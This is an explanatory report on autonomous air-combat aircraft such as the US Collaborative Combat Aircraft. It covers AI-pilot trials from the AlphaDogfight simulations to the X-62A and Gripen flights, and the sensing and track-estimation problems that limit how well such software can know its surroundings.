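# Autonomous air-combat aircraft: the limits of real-time information processing and of exhaustive testing

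## What is an autonomous air-combat aircraft, and what can it do today?

In an autonomous air-combat aircraft, software flies the aircraft and carries out combat tasks, while people set the tasks and their limits. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jet fighters of this kind to fly alongside crewed ones, under a large programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Two comparable aircraft are the Kızılelma, from the Turkish company Baykar, and the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force.

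A pilot on the ground steers older armed drones, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, over a radio link. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) instead receives an instruction, such as to patrol an area of sky, and its software calculates the turns, climbs and speeds.

The Air Force wants these aircraft largely because crewed fighters are expensive and its fleet has shrunk since the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) explains that the planning figure of 1,000 aircraft comes from pairing two CCA with each of 500 advanced fighters. Each CCA would cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter. They could carry extra missiles and sensors, jam enemy radars, or give an enemy more targets to fire missiles at.

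### How the software works

A human or program flying a fighter repeats four steps: sensing, estimating, deciding and acting. Radar, infrared cameras, radio receivers and data links from other aircraft provide measurements. Software combines these measurements into tracks, a process called sensor fusion. Each track is a running estimate of one object's position and motion, including the uncertainty. The pilot or program then decides on an action and carries it out by moving the control surfaces, changing the thrust, pointing the radar or starting a weapon sequence. By then the other aircraft have moved, and the cycle begins again.

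The estimating step tries to recover the state, meaning the true positions, speeds, identities and intentions of everything that matters in the engagement. A radar measures distance and direction. The software can only infer intention from how the other aircraft moves, because no sensor measures it. Errors in one step also affect later steps, so if the track is wrong, the aircraft may fly a perfect turn towards empty sky. Every step also takes time, which adds to latency, the delay between an event and the aircraft's response to it.

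Engineers split the software that runs this cycle into two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and follows commanded headings, heights and speeds. Mission autonomy chooses the tactics and manoeuvres for the task. If a pilot orders a CCA to intercept an approaching aircraft, the mission software picks the route and the moment to turn, and the flight software makes the turn without stalling. A program can be excellent at one of these jobs and poor at the other, so a company's announcement of an "autonomous flight" may not show that its software can do both.

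Shield AI, a US company founded in 2015, sells mission software called Hivemind. Its *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) contrasts the software with autopilots that follow preplanned routes. The company says Hivemind can reroute around obstacles or engage them, coordinate with other aircraft and respond to unexpected conditions. Its slogan, "sense, decide, and act", leaves out estimation, although a decision can be no better than the estimate it relies on.

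There are two broad ways to produce mission software. In rule-based software, engineers write the behaviour down: if a missile is approaching and is closer than some distance, turn away and descend. Reinforcement learning starts from a score instead. Engineers build a simulator and a reward function, which gives points for good outcomes (a firing position behind the opponent) and deducts them for bad ones (hitting the ground). A program then flies a very large number of simulated fights, and a training algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. In symbols, training searches for a policy, a mapping from what the aircraft observes to what it does, that makes the expected value of

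r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that points now count a little more than points later.

An engineer can read a rule and see when it will apply, but nobody can read a large trained network that way, so people learn what it does mostly by running it. Learned software has flown real jets, most famously the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range fights with a crewed F-16. It is harder to tell how much of the CCA software is learned. In February 2026, Shield AI and General Atomics, which builds one of the two CCA designs now in production, each announced its mission software's first flight on a CCA, but neither said whether the software was learned.

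### Near and far combat

In air combat within visual range, typically within a few kilometres, the pilot can see which way the opponent is pointing and turning, and the outcome depends mostly on geometry and speed. Beyond visual range, at tens of kilometres or more, the pilot or the software can track the opponent only through radar returns, infrared signals, radio emissions and reports over data links, any of which may be missing, late or faked. The outcome then depends on which side detects the other first, and on when each side fires and turns away.

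The CCA announcements mainly concern this long-distance fighting, and the missile in the US trials, the radar-guided AIM-120, is designed for it. A good record in close dogfights, where the opponent's position is nearly always known, therefore only partly carries over to long-distance combat.

"Beyond visual range" can also refer to the distance between a drone and its own operator. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation systems command, used it this way when it reported an autonomous mission by a BQM-177A target drone beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator.

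### Developmental and operational testing

In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while a system is still being built. They check, for instance, whether the aircraft held the heading it received or whether a missile separated cleanly. In operational testing, military users find out under realistic conditions whether the system works in its mission. An aircraft can pass every engineering check and still fail in its mission if the enemy jams the data link or the squadron cannot keep enough aircraft ready.

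The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025) describes how CCA testing is divided. The manufacturers lead developmental testing, the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California evaluates independently, and the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, makes operational assessments. The Air Force has involved that squadron early. In an exercise at Edwards, announced in April 2026, its airmen flew YFQ-44A sorties alongside the test wing. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the purpose as operator-driven experimentation to inform tactics and procedures, which is useful but does not establish whether the aircraft is fit for war.

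### One interface, several suppliers

The Air Force buys the aircraft and the mission software separately. It can do this because of the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for how mission software connects to an aircraft. Any compliant software should run on any compliant aircraft, which would let the Air Force change software suppliers without changing the airframe. General Atomics says it demonstrated a similar switch in 2025, when its MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet that often stands in for a CCA, changed in mid-flight from the company's own software to Shield AI's Hivemind.

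The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, from June 2026, names six companies that may supply mission software over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI hold the first production options and are competing in six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software satisfies its users.

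This is a sensible way to buy software, and it gives the testers more to do. A common interface lets a new program exchange data with the aircraft, but the testers still have to check whether the program fights well in it.

### What has flown

The YFQ-42A, a prototype from General Atomics, made its first flight in August 2025. The Air Force said the flying would help it evaluate airworthiness, flight autonomy and mission-system integration. The flying involved no opponent. General Atomics later reported push-button take-offs and landings, and one YFQ-42A has since crashed.

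Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew on 31 October 2025, also with no opponent. Losey (2025), in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*, reported that the Air Force confirmed the flight. Anduril also said it had taken extra time over its software so that the aircraft would not need a remote pilot even on its first flight. Jason Levin, a senior vice president at the company, said there was "no operator with a stick and throttle". The evidence that nobody flew the aircraft remotely is Anduril's word, and the claim concerns only flight autonomy, since a first flight involves almost no tactics.

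Tests of mission software from outside suppliers came next. On 12 February 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) confirmed that Collins had begun semi-autonomous flight testing on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI on the YFQ-44A, both through A-GRA. Details of what the software did come from the companies. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes an operator who switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console and then sent commands, which Collins's Sidekick software carried out for more than four hours. The operator decided what the aircraft should do next, and the software worked out how to do it. Shield AI reported that Hivemind completed all its test points over the Mojave Desert, including "mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviors". Neither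 company mentioned testing against an opponent.

The YFQ-44A also flew with Anduril's own mission software. According to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026), the integration was meant to enable weapons, flights of several aircraft, and work with crewed fighters; all three followed within the year.

**Weapons.** The U.S. Air Force announced the first CCA missile firing on 15 July 2026, according to its list of programme milestones. A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), while Anduril described an end-to-end strike beyond line of sight against a simulated target. The target was digital, so there was no real aircraft to hit.

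The division of labour between operator and software is clearer in this test than in most of the flights. The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator decides whether to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most critical weapons programmes, said that the aircraft can run the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the person decides to shoot and the software carries out the steps that follow. White also called the result "operational validation", which is a strong term for a test of one inert missile against a virtual target that the Air Force itself placed within developmental testing.

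Crewed fighters controlled a stand-in aircraft before they controlled a CCA. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports General Atomics' announcement that in February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 to change waypoints, fly patrols and perform simulated engagements. During the summer, crewed fighters flew next to both CCA designs without controlling them. In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled a CCA in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's statement that the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", "issuing high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) gives the same account. The aircraft's software turned the directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

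Pilots are still working out how much they want to decide themselves. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter acquisition, said that the first pilots to work with CCA wanted all the information and control over every detail. With practice they grew comfortable and began to say, "Nah, I don't need to see that." Seck (2026), in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*, rightly reports the remark as a sign of growing acceptance, but it also means that pilots are coming to rely on the software's picture of the fight without checking it.

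**Several aircraft together.** Shield AI says Hivemind flew several Air Force CCA in formation on 26 October 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). The news came out on 10 November, when *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) added that the aircraft had executed beyond-visual-range tactics against air threats. This is the most advanced mission autonomy announced for CCA. The headline claim doesn't specify what, if anything, played the enemy, or how much the people supervising the flight decided for the formation. The missing detail about the enemy matters because a tactic is much easier to fly correctly when no opponent is trying to disrupt it.

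A third American design, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, has also flown. On 6 October, Stassis (2026) reported the flight in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*. No agreed scale separates the headline's "fully autonomous" from the Air Force's "semi-autonomous". The Air Force uses "semi-autonomous" for aircraft that fly themselves under human direction, and a first flight could fit either label.

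### The Turkish and Australian missile trials

The US programme offers no example of a missile hitting a physical target, but Baykar announced one at the end of November 2025. It said that a Kızılelma had shot down a jet-powered target drone over the Black Sea with a Gökdoğan, a Turkish radar-guided missile for use beyond visual range, and that the aircraft's own radar had found and tracked the target. The test therefore covered the whole chain from sensor to hit, unlike the American firing at a digital target. Baykar gave much more detail about the radar and the missile than about which steps the software carried out and which the ground crew did.

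About a week later, in December, an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 at the Woomera range in South Australia. According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F fighter detected and tracked the target and shared the data, the MQ-28 moved into position, and an operator aboard an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, authorised the shot. The MQ-28 therefore relied on crewed aircraft for much of the sensing and for the decision to fire.

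Both targets were real flying objects that returned real radar echoes, but they had no radar to search for the attacker and no missiles to fire at it. The two trials show that an uncrewed jet can complete an interception, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against an opponent that can fight back.

### The fleet to come

On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the service intends to have at least 500 CCA by 2032, flying many of the missions that crewed fighters fly today. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reports the target and the production names, FQ-42A Vengeance and FQ-44A Fury. Both types are already coming off the production lines. The figures in the June contracts were more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. If the end of the decade means the end of 2030, the plan implies about 350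 more aircraft in the two years after that.

The airframes are in production, but the competition to write their main mission software runs until 2027. The public record up to November 2026 includes real flights, formations and missiles, but no announced case of a CCA finding and fighting an aircraft that was doing its best to hide, deceive and win. That leaves open whether a CCA can know enough about its surroundings soon enough to act, and whether anyone can check before a war that it will act well.

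## How have AI pilots performed in simulators and in real jets?

In August 2020 a computer program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Three years later, software trained by machine learning flew a real jet against a crewed F-16, and since 2025 such programs have also flown long-range engagements over the Baltic and intercepts in California. The trials differ greatly in how the software got its opponent's position. In the 2020 fights, the simulator supplied it directly.

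### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials as a low-risk start to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that aimed to progress to full-size aircraft. Eight teams wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one, close-range combat using only guns.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN, worked. Fifty times per simulated second, the program received a full account of its own aircraft and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude, rotation rates and remaining "health". It then set the throttle and control surfaces. The simulator added no sensor noise to the data, and the program didn't have to find the other aircraft or estimate its path from noisy measurements.

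Nobody fired simulated bullets. A program did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500,

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and nothing at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it sank below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

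The formula didn't depend on which way the target was facing, so a shot from dead ahead scored as much as one from behind. Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, where the opponent can't shoot back. Lockheed Martin's team trained one network to do that, and two more whose reward depended on aim alone. Those two learned to attack from every side, including head-on. A fourth network chose among these three networks ten times a second.

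Head-on shots favoured a program with exact data because they had to be aimed quickly and precisely. Two fighters closing at 1,200 mph cover 1,760 feet every second, so they cross the whole firing zone in about 1.4 seconds. The cone is roughly 105 feet wide at the far end of that zone and 17 feet wide at the near end. In that time, a program with exact coordinates can correct its aim about 70 times. A human has to see the other jet, judge its path and move the stick, and reacting alone takes a few tenths of a second. The scoring rules rewarded brief, very precise shots, which the perfect data made easy. The score also counted only damage, so a near-collision carried no penalty.

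Heron Systems' program beat PHANG-MAN in the final, then won all five fights against the human pilot, call sign "Banger". PHANG-MAN also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Pope and colleagues attribute PHANG-MAN's wins to its aggressive shots from the front and side, and to the pilot's mistakes in giving up a good position.

PHANG-MAN was much less dominant against other software than against the human pilot. In 100 evaluation fights against one of its own component networks, the version that went to the final won 62 and lost 26, partly because some fights started from a bad position. Still, it had hardly mastered dogfighting if it lost a quarter of its fights to a simpler program. That it won every fight against the human suggests that the rules and the data suited software in general.

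Venable (2020), a former Air Force fighter pilot, made the objection about data most vividly in *Are The Days Of Manned Fighters REALLY Numbered?*. He argued that the most important parts of dogfighting are observing an opponent and working out its movement, and that the simulator had done both for the program. He had once had a smaller version of the same advantage. In the early 1990s, he flew alone against two other F-16s whose pilots had to coordinate on his channel because of a faulty radio. He heard them announce their moves and won all five fights.

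Trimble writes in *Does Software Now Allow Fighters To Operate Autonomously?* that a realistic fight would have required sensors covering every direction and enough onboard computing power to infer the enemy's position and intention from the sensors' imperfect data.

The objection limits what the result shows, but the result still matters. Much of the earlier research used crude flight models or had software choose from ready-made manoeuvres. The AlphaDogfight programs learned to fight by directly working the controls of a detailed F-16 model, which is difficult even with perfect information.

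Pope and colleagues also report that the same network produced slightly different outputs on different graphics chips, starting at about the sixth decimal place. Repeated fifty times a second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss, and the team had to cut off the extra decimals to get consistent behaviour. Real sensor errors are far larger. Such noise wouldn't necessarily make the program lose more often, since a small disturbance can also turn a loss into a win, but tiny differences can evidently decide a single fight. The team listed imperfect information and partial knowledge among the things to add to the simulator.

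### The X-62A dogfights

DARPA had planned to try the software on small-scale aircraft next, but went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew their programs on it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The jet was real, but the opponents and weapons were simulated, so the enemy's position still came from a computer. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

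The team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023. Over that period, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The engineers sometimes produced a new version within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit throughout and could disconnect the software at any moment.

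In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. The testers started with defensive set-ups, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. Their closing speed was 1,200 mph, fast enough to cover that distance in a little over one second. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

The software also had to follow rules that the 2020 programs could ignore. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Defense Department summary that lists collision avoidance, limits on how the aircraft may fly, combat training rules and clear lines of fire. DARPA says the X-62A never broke the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight, which was new for a learned program in control of a fighter.

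The F-16 supplied its own position to the X-62A over a data link. Hefron told reporters, in remarks published by The War Zone, that the team had fitted pods to both aircraft to create the link, and that the X-62A's computers passed the F-16's state to the software. He disagreed that this amounted to giving the software the exact truth, because "there is still noise in that data", but Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, spoke at the same briefing of an aircraft that receives "perfect state data". Whatever the quality of the data, the X-62A was fighting an opponent that continuously reported its position, which no enemy would do.

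The X-62A had little choice, because it carried no sensors that could track an opponent in every direction. A nose radar covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, and in a turning fight the opponent is outside that cone much of the time.

A later account from the Air Force seems to conflict with Hefron's. Chase Kohler, a spokesman at Edwards Air Force Base, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that in dogfight tests in 2024, human operators locked onto the targets while the software flew. Hefron's account is the better guide to the 2023 flights because he ran the programme and described the equipment in detail. Kohler may have been describing later flights. The software did not find the target itself in either account.

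Valpiani explained that nearly perfect sensor data let engineers judge the flying on its own. When a program with bad data flies badly, they can't easily tell whether the sensing or the flying is at fault. Even with nearly perfect data, they found many deviations from what the simulator had predicted. Hefron compared the stage they had reached to a self-driving car that performs well on a closed track but would fail in downtown San Francisco.

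Officials have never published the score. Valpiani cited "national security reasons" for withholding it and said the programs "performed well in general". Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of what the team tested. That is fair for a safety-focused research programme, but without the score, outsiders cannot judge how well the software fought.

The closest thing to a result came from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. In December 2023 he said that DARPA had just briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't specify whether the fights took place in the air or in a simulator. His qualification about the test's structure also matters, because structure had contributed so much to the outcome in 2020. Kendall did trust the software enough to ride in the X-62A in May 2024 while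 it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 mph (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

### Centaur on the Gripen E

The next public trial was of long-range combat, where both sides depend on sensors. The Swedish manufacturer Saab installed Centaur, a program made by the German defence technology company Helsing, on a Gripen E, a fighter currently in production. Helsing (2025) describes flights over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June 2025 in which the pilot handed control to Centaur and could take it back at any time.

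Centaur learned by reinforcement learning, practising against copies of itself. Antoine Bordes, a Helsing vice president, estimated that by the third flight it had accumulated the equivalent of about 50 pilot-years of experience, which took a few hours to simulate.

The opponent on the third flight was a crewed Gripen D. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the Gripen E's own sensors acquired the target, while an airborne early-warning aircraft gave both fighters additional targeting data. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire a simulated missile. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs switched off the command-and-control data to see how the program performed with less information.

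Those runs directly tested how much the program relied on outside information, but the companies did not publish how Centaur's performance changed in them or how many engagements it won. Saab (2025) called the first three flights a success. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with Centaur, said only that "it is not a given" that a human pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities". Both companies have a product to sell, and without scores neither statement is strong evidence of how well Centaur performs.

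Even so, the Centaur flights partly answer Venable's objection. Centaur acted on a real fighter's sensor data about a real aircraft that was not sending its position. The Gripen's existing radar and software, designed to give a human pilot a usable picture, probably did much of the processing that turned measurements into tracks. Centaur had to make good decisions with that picture despite its gaps. Helsing's account mentions no jamming or decoys, so the picture may have been much cleaner than it would be in a war.

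Saab has since developed its own AI agents through what it calls its Artificial Intelligence Fighter Pilot Academy. They have flown on the Gripen E since 2025, according to Felstead (2026) in *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents*. Singsit (2026), in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*, reports that one of them controlled the aircraft in beyond-visual-range scenarios. The French manufacturer Dassault has also begun AI trials on its Rafale. Shephard's *Rafale AI trials highlight shift towards operational fighter testbeds* describes both companies' trials as part of a wider move to testing AI on ordinary combat aircraft. These aircraft already carry a full set of sensors, unlike the X-62A.

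### A live sensor for the X-62A

In May 2025, the month of Centaur's first flight, an Air Force test pilot published *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*. According to the paper, the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, opponents that don't cooperate, and any mission other than air-to-air combat.

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin have since worked on the first item, beginning with more manoeuvring. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that one of its programs had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the jet (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*). In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran a series called HAVE HEAT with an infrared sensor, the Legion Pod, on the aircraft. The Air Force did not release the results until August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts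 with IRST Pod*).

The pod detects and follows another aircraft by its heat, which gives a good direction to the target but does not directly measure distance. Over eight flights, the X-62A intercepted a crewed T-38, a small jet trainer, 27 times. The software steered the X-62A into a tactical position behind or near the T-38 as the sensor data came in. Kohler said that this time the software itself also locked onto the target, which he called a first for the aircraft.

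It is less clear how much of the perceiving the AI program did. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes a pod that tracks the T-38 and feeds the data to the program, which flies the aircraft. By that description, the pod's software did a good part of the estimating. This arrangement is normal, and a CCA will probably use something like it, but it means the trial tested the program's ability to act on a live track more than its ability to produce one.

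A Lockheed Martin vice president, Ron Fehlen, said the trial showed that the company's AI could "reliably" connect sensing to action. The company reported 27 successes but not the number of failed attempts, so readers can't judge how reliable the AI was. It also didn't describe any attempt by the T-38 to escape. Tracking a trainer on a predictable course is far easier for a sensor than tracking a target in a turning fight, where the target may leave its view several times a minute.

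The Test Pilot School flew a second series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in the same month. It put another supplier's program on the jet and tested rules that keep the software within limits set by its users, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the X-62A had already carried an automatic safety monitor of this general kind in September 2024, with a human pilot flying.

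The Air Force is now fitting the X-62A with PhantomStrike, a compact radar from RTX that steers its beam electronically and will supply the distance measurements that the infrared pod lacks. Kohler expected the installation, ground tests and a few limited flights to be finished by the end of 2026, with more demanding tests from early 2027. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*, researchers will be able to use both the radar and the pod to study sensor fusion in flight.

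### Control, tactics and perception

By late 2026 there was little doubt that learned programs could control a fighter jet. They had flown F-16s and Gripens through hard manoeuvres near other aircraft, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that AI systems "routinely" fly mock dogfights. This evidence is somewhat limited, because every one of these flights had a safety pilot aboard who could step in.

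There is good evidence of how well AI pilots' tactics work in simulators, but little from real jets. In 2020, two programs won every simulated round against expert pilots, under rules that gave the programs an advantage. The Air Force, Saab and Helsing all describe their real flights favourably, but none has released a score. The software probably doesn't fight badly, given how much money and flying followed the simulator wins, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell how it compares with a human pilot.

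DARPA itself places the unfinished work in perception. Its successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), concerns groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. Trimble, in *DARPA Moves Autonomous Air Combat To Beyond Visual Range*, put its launch budget at $70 million. DARPA's *AIR* lists the "previously avoided" problems that the programme has to take on, including fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions, uncertain knowledge of both the enemy and one's own side, and deception. The AlphaDogfight simulator left out most of these problems, and the data link of 2023 made it unnecessary to solve them.

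The programme uses F-16s from a project called VENOM, which fits standard jets with a kit that automates the flight controls and sensors and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Hefron had said in 2024 that these jets would sense their surroundings in ways the X-62A could not. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI program was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing AIR, said in the announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of a modern war.

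The VENOM flights announced so far involve single aircraft. Valpiani's successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, told Shephard that flights with several aircraft are the planned next stage (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). AIR contractor STR's work on sensor fusion and prediction runs through 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence*. The Air Force's deadline for choosing its main supplier of CCA mission software is summer 2027, so it will probably have to choose before that research is complete.

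## Why is it hard for the aircraft to know what is around it?

An aircraft's sensors measure only part of what matters in a fight, with errors and interruptions, and its software has to infer the rest. Researchers call this partial observability. A chess program can choose its move from the board alone, because both sides' pieces are in plain view. A poker player has to judge the hidden cards from the bets so far. Air combat is closer to poker. The best that software can have in place of the true state s is a belief,

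b(s) = P(s | all measurements so far),

which is the probability of each possible state, given everything the sensors have reported.

Less likely states can matter as much as the most likely one. If the radar shows one fighter, but there is a 30% chance that another is flying close behind it, a careful pilot may keep away from both. The aircraft's actions also change what it and the enemy will know next. Turning towards a contact brings it into the radar's view, but switching the radar on helps an enemy with a suitable receiver find the aircraft.

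Much of the research on combat software skips this inference. The AlphaDogfight simulator did so in 2020, and so does some newer work. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) describes a program that receives 19 numbers at each step. Eight describe the aircraft itself, six describe the position and motion of the nearest enemy, and five describe the nearest incoming missile. A real aircraft would have to estimate the eleven numbers about the enemy and the missile. The program receives no information about other enemies.

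*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a more realistic simulator for long-range combat. Radars differ by aircraft type, and an aircraft can fire only at a target it is tracking. But the program still receives a table with a separate row for each aircraft or missile, so it never has to work out which radar echo came from which aircraft.

### What the sensors measure and miss

A radar measures distance by sending out radio pulses and timing their echoes. The direction of the beam gives a bearing, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the target is approaching or receding. The distance is usually more accurate than the bearing. An error of one milliradian in direction, about a seventeenth of a degree, misplaces a target 50 km away by 50 m. The echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on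 the way back. A target twice as far away therefore returns an echo one-sixteenth as strong.

Fighter radars mostly point forwards. A radar that reaches 60 degrees to every side of the nose covers only a quarter of the directions around the aircraft. Even inside that cone, it can miss a target flying at right angles to the beam. The target's own motion takes it neither towards nor away from the radar, so its echo resembles the ground's, and software that filters out ground echoes may discard it.

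An infrared search-and-track sensor, such as the Legion Pod on the X-62A, transmits nothing that an enemy could detect, but cloud can block its view. It cannot measure distance directly, and neither can cameras. The War Zone notes that even a set of cameras covering every direction produces flat images that don't show distance or closing speed, although machine learning may recover some of that information. A radar warning receiver picks up the enemy's radar transmissions and can often recognise the type of radar and its rough direction, but it picks up nothing if the enemy's radar is off.

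Data links can fill any of these gaps with reports from other aircraft, ships or ground radars, but the reports may arrive late or not at all, and they are often too coarse for close combat. At very short range, according to The War Zone, the tracks these sources provide for a friendly fighter and its opponent can merge.

In a turning fight, sensing often gets harder as the opponent gets closer, because the opponent keeps leaving the radar's cone and the direction to it can change by tens of degrees a second. Human pilots turn their heads to keep the opponent in view because, as their saying goes, "lose sight, lose the fight". Designers can cover the blind sectors with small radars or infrared cameras around the airframe, and the F-35 already carries six such cameras. But a CCA has to be cheap, which limits how many sensors it can carry.

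### From echoes to tracks

A radar receiver always picks up random noise, so the software counts a signal as a detection only if it exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the radar miss more weak or distant targets. If the radar checks a million combinations of direction, distance and speed in each sweep, a false-alarm rate of one in a million still produces about one false alarm per sweep.

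Between detections, the software moves each track forward, usually on the assumption that the target will hold its course or keep turning at the same rate. An opponent can break that assumption at any moment. A fighter that pulls 6 g accelerates sideways at about 58.8 metres per second squared. If it begins its turn just as the sensors lose it, its distance from the straight-line prediction after t seconds is roughly

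d = ½ × 58.8 × t² metres.

After 2 seconds that is about 118 m, and after 5 seconds about 735 m. (The formula treats the acceleration as pointing one way throughout. For a jet flying round a curve at 250 metres per second, the five-second figure is nearer 710 m.)

How much this matters depends on the range. The firing cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials was about 32 m wide at its far end, so a two-second gap would ruin a shot. For a radar 50 km away, 735 m spans less than one degree, and the radar can easily search the area again. But gaps at long range can last much longer, and in half a minute a fighter can turn round and fly several kilometres the other way.

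When new measurements arrive, the software has to match them to its tracks. With ten measurements and ten tracks, there are ten choices for the first measurement, nine for the next and so on, which makes 3,628,800 possible ways to pair them. The software can avoid trying them all by ruling out pairs that lie too far apart, and standard algorithms find the pairing with the smallest total mismatch in about a thousand steps.

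The harder problem is that the best-fitting pairing may be wrong. When a friendly aircraft and an enemy cross close together, the software can swap their tracks and label the enemy "friendly". A long gap between measurements makes this more likely, because the software has to accept the next measurement from a wider area. Missed detections and false alarms add more possible pairings. A tracker can put off the decision by keeping several pairings until later measurements fit one of them better, but two sweeps of ten targets already allow about 13 trillion combinations, so it has to drop the unlikely ones early and will sometimes drop the right one.

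Once it has matched a measurement to a track, the software corrects the track. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. In its simplest form,

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. If P is the square of the prediction's typical error and R the square of the measurement's, then K = P / (P + R).

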